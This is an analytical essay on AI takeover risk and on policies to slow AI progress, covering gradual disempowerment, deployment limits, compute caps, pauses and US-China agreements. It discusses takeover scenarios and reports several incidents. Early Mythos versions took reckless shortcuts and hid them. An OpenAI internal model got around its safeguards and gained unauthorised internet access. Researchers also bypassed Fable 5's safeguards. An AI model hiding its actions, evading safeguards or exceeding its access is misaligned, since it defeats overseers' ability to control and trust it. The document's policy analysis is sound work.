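Several companies and governments will have advanced AI, and they might use it to stop any one system from taking over. Karnofsky considers this a good objection to many stories about new weapons, but doubts that it applies to AI. He argues that if AI systems in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with each other, the outcome depends on how their total number and resources compare with those of humans.

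The argument that AI systems could overpower humans through their numbers depends heavily on those systems cooperating. Systems from competing developers, trained to serve different customers, might have no more in common with each other than with people. If half of all AI systems helped humans resist, the other half would face an equal number of equally skilled systems as well as human armies, and their opponents would control most factories. The argument is therefore much stronger if a single model does most of the world's work, or if all developers make the same mistakes in training.

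Governments could also prepare. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises RAND's advice that the United States track computing power at home and abroad, train regulators and write plans for responding to AI crises. RAND also recommends overhauling the country's security institutions, which suggests these institutions are not ready now.

Humans may have little time to respond to a takeover. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. Competition could also make governments less willing to intervene. Christiano fears that if American companies slowed down for safety, a foreign power could steal their models or methods and race ahead. According to Constantin, he estimates that fixing the companies' security would take at least a few months, and possibly six to 12 months. His whole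 takeover scenario takes about that long, so a response that began only after the first clear warning would probably come too late.

### Handing over power without a conflict

Humans could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without human labour. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers. Consumer spending, which depends largely on those wages, makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI replaced workers, companies and governments would have much less reason to provide what people want.

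Humans could lose control without any company intending it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. People would also invest less in skills they expected AI to take over, which would give employers less reason to keep them. Governments might try to protect human influence, but companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. And a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would need its citizens' support less.

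Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version of the outcome in which people stay rich through investments or public payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. Strong economic growth could hide this loss of influence. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

In Binder's simpler model, a fully automated sector takes roughly five to twelve years to grow as large as the rest of the economy. If workers still earned 60% of the income in the rest of the economy, their share of total income would by then have fallen to 30%, and it would reach 15% once the automated sector was three times as large as the rest. Political influence would presumably last longer than wages, because people would keep their votes and property until someone changed the law. The gradual route therefore probably takes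 a decade or more from full automation, and could take several decades.

The shift of control from humans to AI might also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while people still did a third of essential work, they would keep much of their leverage. A firm can also take back decisions from AI while it still employs people who know how to make them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressure in one part of society would undermine resistance in the others, so a country trying to protect its voters would still have to cope with companies that no longer needed workers.

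Unlike a sudden takeover, the gradual transfer of control can begin before AI surpasses humans, since a company may prefer a system that is slightly worse than its managers but much cheaper. The gradual transfer also makes a later takeover easier. If superintelligence arrived ten years into this process, AI would already be managing much of the economy, and fewer people would be able to run it without AI.

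## What limits on deployment slow and what they leave untouched

Governments could slow the gradual transfer of power to AI by restricting who may use the best models, and for what. Businesses can't replace staff with models they aren't allowed to use. But the company that built a model can usually keep using it, including for AI research. So these restrictions would delay the point where AI surpasses humans only to the extent that AI development depends on public use of the models.

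### What developers get from public use

The public's main contribution to AI research is money. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* describes deployment as one of the main ways companies justify their spending on leading models. A company that loses sales keeps the chips it already has, so research slows only as the company buys fewer new ones than it would have. Suppose its research compute would have grown fourfold a year, and lost revenue cuts this to twofold. If labour and compute have equal weight in the Cobb–Douglas formula and labour is unaffected, software progress would be 16% slower after six months than without the loss, 29% after a year and 50% after two. Investors might replace the lost revenue if they expected the limit to be short.

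A deployment limit might speed up research at first. If customers had been using half of a company's chips, moving those chips to research would double research compute and, by the same formula, make progress 41% faster until the money ran out. The real gain would be smaller because many customers would switch to the company's older models. Releasing a model also takes staff time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

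Public use also provides data from real work. AI research needs little of this data if, as Patel argues, AI researchers can make most improvements to training data themselves. Data from hospitals or law firms is harder to replace. A deployment limit would therefore slow AI's progress in other jobs more than in AI research, and could lengthen the time from SAR to TED-AI. The effect would be small if, as Forethought expects, automated researchers soon find methods that learn from far fewer examples.

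Outsiders also find faults in a model, and Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customer data partly so it can study how people get around the model's safeguards. But fixing these faults mostly makes a model safer to sell and does little to improve its research ability.

### Research that needs no customers

The research feedback loop can run almost entirely inside an AI company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In April, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours,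 using about $18,000 of compute. None of this work required a customer, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

| Process | What it needs from public use | Effect of a deployment limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing human workers | Permission to run the model | Delays it for as long as the limit lasts |
| Spread into power grids, banks and hospitals | Permission, then time to rebuild systems around AI | Delays it, and keeps switching AI off a realistic option |
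| Learning other occupations | Data and feedback from those jobs | Slows it, unless new methods need little data |
| Buying chips | Revenue or investors' confidence | Slows it after months or years |
| AI research inside the company | Nothing directly | Hardly changes it until chips run short |

A long, strict limit on deployment could slow the research loop considerably, but an intelligence explosion that took only a year would be over before most of that slowdown took effect.

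### A release held back for six months

Suppose a company has always released its models as soon as they were ready, and now has to hold each one back for six months. If its internal progress runs at twice the old pace, by the time a model reaches the public, the company's newest system is ahead of it by what used to be a year of progress.

The gap between public and internal models depends on the pace multiplier. With the same six-month delay, a multiplier of 3 leaves the public behind by the amount of progress that used to take 18 months, and a multiplier of 10 by the amount that used to take five years. Public models would still improve as quickly as internal ones, but six months later. If the company developed superintelligence, the public would get it six months afterwards, and the delay would hardly have changed when the company developed it.

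After a single six-month delay, a company can skip the model it held back and release its newest one, so users get in one day the progress that used to take a year. Schools, employers and security teams would have no chance to adjust to the steps in between.

### The restrictions on Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model notes that the company's safety policy did not require this decision. *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They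 could use the model only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, 15 weeks after staff began using it, the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. There is no sign that holding back Mythos Preview slowed development. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was working more autonomously than any model before it, and the company had a successor ready for release within four months.

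The US government imposed the second restriction. On 12 June, three days after the release, it barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter imposing the ban. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

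The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimising the problem, but if it was right, the suspension denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Before Fable 5 returned, the company trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

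The order also affected AI development, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), but it can't have slowed progress much. If losing the models had returned the whole company from twice the old pace to the old pace for 19 days, the lost progress would equal less than ten days' work at the faster pace. By August Anthropic had an even stronger internal model, and METR judged in the autumn that the company's pace had roughly doubled over the past year, though a yearly average could hide a short dip.

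*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. OpenAI later slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

### Whether the gap makes the outcome safer

Holding back a model can protect people from those who would misuse it. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and defenders could start repairing them before the public had a comparable model. Finding flaws became so easy that fixing them was the bottleneck, so the delay helped only as far as defenders could keep up with repairs. The delay also stops helping once a less cautious developer releases a similar model.

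Limits on deployment would not remove the risk of AI takeover, because the most capable systems are already running inside the companies that build them. OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, so a ban on public release would not have prevented the break-in. Delaying deployment would also leave time for the leak or theft that Christiano described to Patel.

A model that stays inside the company may also get less testing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, which appears stronger than Mythos 5. The company has no plans to release it but uses it heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 had not gone through all the tests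 Anthropic runs before a release. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models to test them before broad release. It is unclear how that promise applies to a model the company does not plan to release.

Companies can choose to disclose their internal models, however. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results. But participation was voluntary, and the assessment covered only one month.

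A gap between internal and public models probably reduces misuse for a few months. It does little to reduce the risk of AI takeover, and it increases that risk if outsiders no longer know what the company is running.

### Human review and the law on internal use

Limits on *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, directly affect the research loop. One such limit is a requirement for human review. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of human checking. If AI does everything else 20 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 hours, about seven times as fast as before. As long as people spend 10 hours checking, the project can never be more than ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes.

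At Anthropic, Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. A rule that required only "review" would therefore slow research much less than one that required review by a person.

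A company can also test each model before its staff start using it. Anthropic first did this with Mythos Preview, which it kept out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours. About a dozen sets of tests found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and the company went ahead with internal use. It later saw a few dozen significant incidents, mostly with early versions, which sometimes took reckless shortcuts and tried to hide what they had done. The review had missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because it was rare and tended to appear in long work sessions that the tests could not imitate well.

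A more thorough review would take longer, and it would slow progress by a larger fraction as development accelerated. If a company needs three months to develop each generation of AI and then stops for a 30-day review, progress slows by about a quarter. If automation has shortened development to a week, the same review slows progress by about four-fifths. A 24-hour review would slow progress by about 1% in the first case and 12% in the second. A company would therefore be most tempted to shorten its reviews during an intelligence explosion, when its models were changing fastest.

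Current laws require no fixed waiting period. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers catastrophic risks from developing, storing and using leading models as well as from deploying them, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. According to METR, they must also report certain incidents, including a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules make internal use more visible, but a company doesn't need the state's permission to start using a new model. A quarterly summary could also arrive too late to matter if AI went from automating research to superintelligence in a few months.

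The European Union's rules are less clear on this point. Many duties under its AI Act apply once a company places a model on the market, which leaves doubt about models used only inside the company. The EU's Code of Practice goes further, because companies that sign it agree to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That could stop internal use, but the company makes the decision itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is also voluntary, though signing it is one way to comply with the Act.

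### Slow adoption as the main constraint

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that the work of adopting AI already greatly slows its effects on society. Before a new ability changes the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. If they are right, a six-month limit on deployment would delay economic change by less than that, because many organisations would still be learning to use earlier models.

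Narayanan's evidence for slow adoption, as quoted by O'Reilly, includes figures on early use of reasoning models from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. Narayanan does not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. Binder replies that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. He adds that hiring AI workers would be more like hiring skilled people than like replacing horses with cars, and that a few years of slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion.

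A stronger reply is that automated AI research needs only one organisation, the developer, to adopt AI. In about 15 months, Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to having Claude write most of it. It had expert users, a strong commercial motive and no outside customer to persuade. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly concede that someone misusing AI can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

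Their argument partly applies inside AI companies too. Human reviewers are in short supply, and Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. But an AI company can change its procedures in weeks, while a hospital may have to wait for regulators, suppliers and insurers.

Slow adoption is also a reason to doubt that sweeping deployment limits are worth their drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan want strong justification for measures that act on predicted harm, restrict companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal process of government. The June order arguably did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have governments invest in making society more resilient, though they accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time.

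The two sides are partly forecasting different events. Slow adoption could put years between AI outperforming experts and AI outproducing humans across the economy, but it would do little to delay the first. Even superintelligent researchers could not learn in a month what a drug does to patients over decades.

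## What caps, slower growth and pauses would change

A growth limit can delay takeoff, slow it, or both. A pause during which companies keep buying chips delays takeoff but makes it faster once it starts.

### Slower growth in compute

The mildest growth limit leaves companies free to do any research they like but slows the growth of their computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what this would do to METR's time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI can complete. In their model, time horizons depend on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. In the long run,

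growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. In the brackets, the 1 represents the effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect of the better algorithms that more experiments produce. λ and β play the same roles as in the growth equation, with experiment compute in place of labour. OpenAI's compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates up to 2025, which implies that e is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of time horizons.

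If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, as it did in those years, AI would take just over two and a half years to go from eight-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours). If compute grew half as fast, it would take just over five years.

OpenAI's spending projections implied that its compute would grow more slowly after about 2028. On that path, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

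The experimental evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both. The rise levelled off slightly among the largest models. If that effect is real, slower compute growth would delay AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

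Time horizons have also departed from the pattern since then, lately growing about tenfold a year even though growth in AI chip sales has held steady since 2024. Either companies found better uses for the compute they had, or progress now depends less on compute.

The model's most important assumption is that automated researchers can't replace compute, however many there are, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The model is therefore most useful for estimating how much slower chip growth would delay the *start* of takeoff. Once AI does the research, the effect depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments, which is unsettled. If it substitutes well, a chip slowdown that would delay progress by years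 before automation could cause a much shorter delay afterwards.

### Caps on research compute

A cap on a company's research compute takes effect immediately. In the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour stays the same, halving research compute reduces the pace to 73% of what it was (0.5^0.45), and cutting compute by 90% reduces it to 35%.

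But automated researchers also run on chips, so a cap that covers their compute reduces research labour as well as experiments. The exponents on these two inputs add up to 1, so halving the compute for both halves the pace of research.

| Research compute left after the cut | Pace if labour is unchanged | Pace if AI does all the research and the cap covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 23% | 52% | 23% |
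| 10% | 35% | 10% |

As a company automates its research, the last column comes to describe it better than the middle one, so the same cap would slow takeoff more than it slowed the approach to takeoff. At 35% of the old pace, a year's software progress takes 34 months, and at 10% it takes ten years.

Deep cuts to compute may slow progress more than the middle column indicates. With equal weights on labour and compute, a 90% cut leaves 32% of the pace under the Cobb–Douglas formula but only 24% under a CES formula with a ρ of −0.4, in which labour is a poorer substitute for the lost experiments.

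Freezing research compute at first slows software progress less than cutting it does. If compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, each year of the freeze reduces the pace of progress by a further factor of 2.5^0.45, or about 1.5, relative to what it would have been. The freeze has as much effect as a 50% cut after nine months and a 90% cut after two and a half years.

The AI Futures Project proposed a cap of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Its example is a company that uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. The cap would cut research compute to 23% of its previous level (the 23% row of the table), which sets it back about a year if the company's total compute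 is growing fourfold a year, or 19 months if it is growing 2.5-fold. Research compute then grows again from the lower level, because the cap is a percentage of the total. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

### Waiting periods

Another proposal is to make companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Takeoff would therefore start later, and the time from SAR to TED-AI would grow by 1.5 to 3 months. A 14-day wait would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. These delays are medians of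 wide ranges.

A fixed wait is a bigger setback as progress accelerates, because a two-week-old AI system is then further behind the newest one. Postponing a single training run has a much smaller effect. In the same model, starting a pretraining run (the main stage of training) six weeks late delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because all other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

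### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled full pauses in two papers in November 2026. Both use the AI Futures Project's estimate that takeoff, from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, lasts 18 months at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a company whose compute doubles every six months, with half of it going to capability research. Quadrupling the research compute doubles the pace of progress, and research is ten times as fast with the AI available at the end of takeoff as with the AI available at the start. As a result, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

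If the company pauses at the beginning, its chips keep accumulating. After a year it has four times as many, and it could repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of them. If it goes back to using half, takeoff is much faster. Gan's equations imply these times:

| Pause at the start | Takeoff after the restart | Total time until TED-AI | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months | none |
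| 1 year | 11 months | 23 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 30.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 39.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause delays TED-AI by only five months, and it shortens takeoff by almost seven months, when people would most need time to react. Takeoff shortens less if chips accumulate more slowly. If compute doubles every nine months, as AI chip sales recently have, a one-year pause would shorten an 18-month takeoff to just under 13 months.

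In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant warned that progress might partly catch up after a pause, so powerful AI would arrive later but "crunch time" would be shorter. *We're Not Ready* describes a similar danger in partial pauses, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that lets algorithms and hardware keep improving.

Limiting the company's compute after the pause would prevent this. If it resumes with an eighth of its compute, takeoff lasts the full 18 months and every milestone arrives a year late. Limiting chip purchases during the pause would have a similar effect, but customers would lose the extra capacity.

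### When a pause buys safety

Whether the delay reduces risk depends on how the company uses it. Gan separates the danger of running a model for another month from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause prevents only the second, since the current model keeps running. Safety research reduces both dangers for every later model, so pausing for another month is worthwhile if that month's research reduces future danger by more than the current model adds.

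A pause easily passes this test at the start of takeoff. The danger ahead totals 1.39 on Gan's scale, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of safety research at the usual level lowers that total by about 0.12, while running the first model for a month adds about 0.002. A pause begins to add more risk than it removes about two months before the end of takeoff, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger lies ahead. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only adds risk.

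Much of this follows directly from the inputs. The 75% risk and the 40% risk after a one-year pause are both the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the second. Nobody has measured that productivity. The model is more informative about how to use a pause. If all the capability researchers' compute goes to safety for a year, the risk falls to 15%, provided the company then repeats the original path at the original pace. The risk is 20% in a version where the company pauses six weeks later and returns to its full research share.

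The productivity of safety research also limits what a government can promise. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep the risk below about 1.6% per company per month without delaying at least one milestone by more than a year.

People also disagree about when to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more useful to study, and by the same logic later ones might be better still. In Gan's scenario, however, waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of what researchers learn early stops applying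 to later models. The best time to start a pause is then the tenth month, but this lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

### Pausing while a rival continues

Gan's second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a rival country six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it initially gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas and would gradually run out of them. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe.

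| Policy | If the danger ends once one country reaches TED-AI | If it lasts until both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for a year and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for two years and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

The middle column assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other country's AI, for example through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the pauses achieve much less, because the rival still goes through its own takeoff and learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate. So the case for a temporary pause depends heavily on what the first country could do with TED-AI.

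Accumulating chips also make an agreement harder to enforce. A rival that secretly resumed research at the start of a joint pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader's frozen models. If it resumed one year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and two years in, 5.7 months, even though neither country's models had improved in the meantime. The leader would have to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

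With Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, both countries would find the necessary monitoring worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement can last about 25 months. Doubling compute every three months instead of six cuts the 19 months to 11, so slower chip growth would presumably lengthen the agreement.

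A limit that makes one country's AI safer can increase global risk. In the model, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if nobody else is developing AI, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% if a rival is racing too. The ceiling slows the leader mostly at the end of takeoff, which gives the rival time to catch up when the rival's own AI is most dangerous. Fixing the shares of compute at 5% for capability research and 25% for safety spreads the delay more evenly, and the global risk falls to 41%.

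### The case for pausing now

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. According to Patel, Christiano also thinks no single current approach to alignment has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

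The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a possible deal of this kind. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited ones. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the longest pause sustainable in Gan's basic example, so it would require much cheaper monitoring or much slower chip growth than he assumes. The project also expects SAR in 2027 if nobody slows down, two years before the deal, so an earlier limit would be needed too.

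Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer pause alone by stopping capability research and moving the staff to alignment and products, then resume if others do not follow. The company could define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is easier than writing one definition for the whole industry. If rivals did not pause, the company would lose some ground, but it could limit the loss by choosing when to resume.

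### Objections and replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He finds it more promising to adjust the pace, going faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't keep up.

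The fear of losing to China is probably the most influential objection to limiting AI growth. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which matters more than a research lead of a few months. If both countries used 64% of their compute to improve AI and the United States then capped its share at 15%, American companies together would still have about twice as much research compute as China. But if three American companies split that compute equally while China pooled all of its research compute, each company would have about 30% less than the Chinese project. Parrack discusses this problem as a possible objection.

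Slowing American companies would also slow China to some extent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. In Gan's model, this effect is why a halted leader stays ahead for 12 months instead of six.

The risk of theft counts both for and against a pause. If security is poor, a pause is riskier, because a thief could keep developing a stolen model while everyone else has stopped. But nobody can steal a model that hasn't been built, and a pause gives companies time to improve their security. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. If a start-up could do that, a government's hackers probably could too.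 This favours Christiano's order, in which companies fix their security before they build anything more capable.

A formal agreement with China has to offer it something. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. In Gan's example, if the leader expected 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19.

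Nearly all of these limits require outsiders to know how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise do forbidden research on compute that nobody monitors. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under commercial pressure would look for loopholes and auditors would have to decide which experiments count as capability research. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures.

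Limits on AI's growth would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so even a short delay could lead to many deaths. In Gan's scenario, a year devoted to safety is followed by a restart in which all spare compute also goes to safety. Customers lose 13% of the value that AI services would otherwise provide over five years, and they get nothing for the first two and a half years. A compute cap would be easier on them. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving compute away from capability research raises customers' share of compute from 19% to 51%, so people would get more use out of existing models while they waited for better ones.

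KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also doubts that a halt would last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Her reply is strong if the chance of catastrophe is close to the 75% in Gan's scenario. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5–10%. At those odds, a short delay could still be worthwhile if it greatly reduced the risk, but the argument would depend much more on how well the extra time was used.

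### Where matters stand

Companies have begun to slow down, but only slightly. In his September essay, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI had been accelerating its own development since the summer, and that a more capable group of agents could have done far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that every leading developer admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

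On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model until at least January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any model that "advances the frontier" to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that the postponement gains a few days, and the waiting period a few weeks if Anthropic maintains it throughout takeoff. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models the same month, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) lists OpenAI's delay among several recent steps.

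METR thinks Anthropic's July models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but Anthropic went on to develop stronger ones. Amodei now wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Lifland would rather cap research compute, because he thinks that, given the current state of risk assessment, decisions to block particular models would inevitably rest on contested judgements. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

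Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

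SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, comes closer to the limits that the AI Futures Project has modelled. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research, including the compute that runs their AI agents. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027. In the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, the median date for SAR is February.
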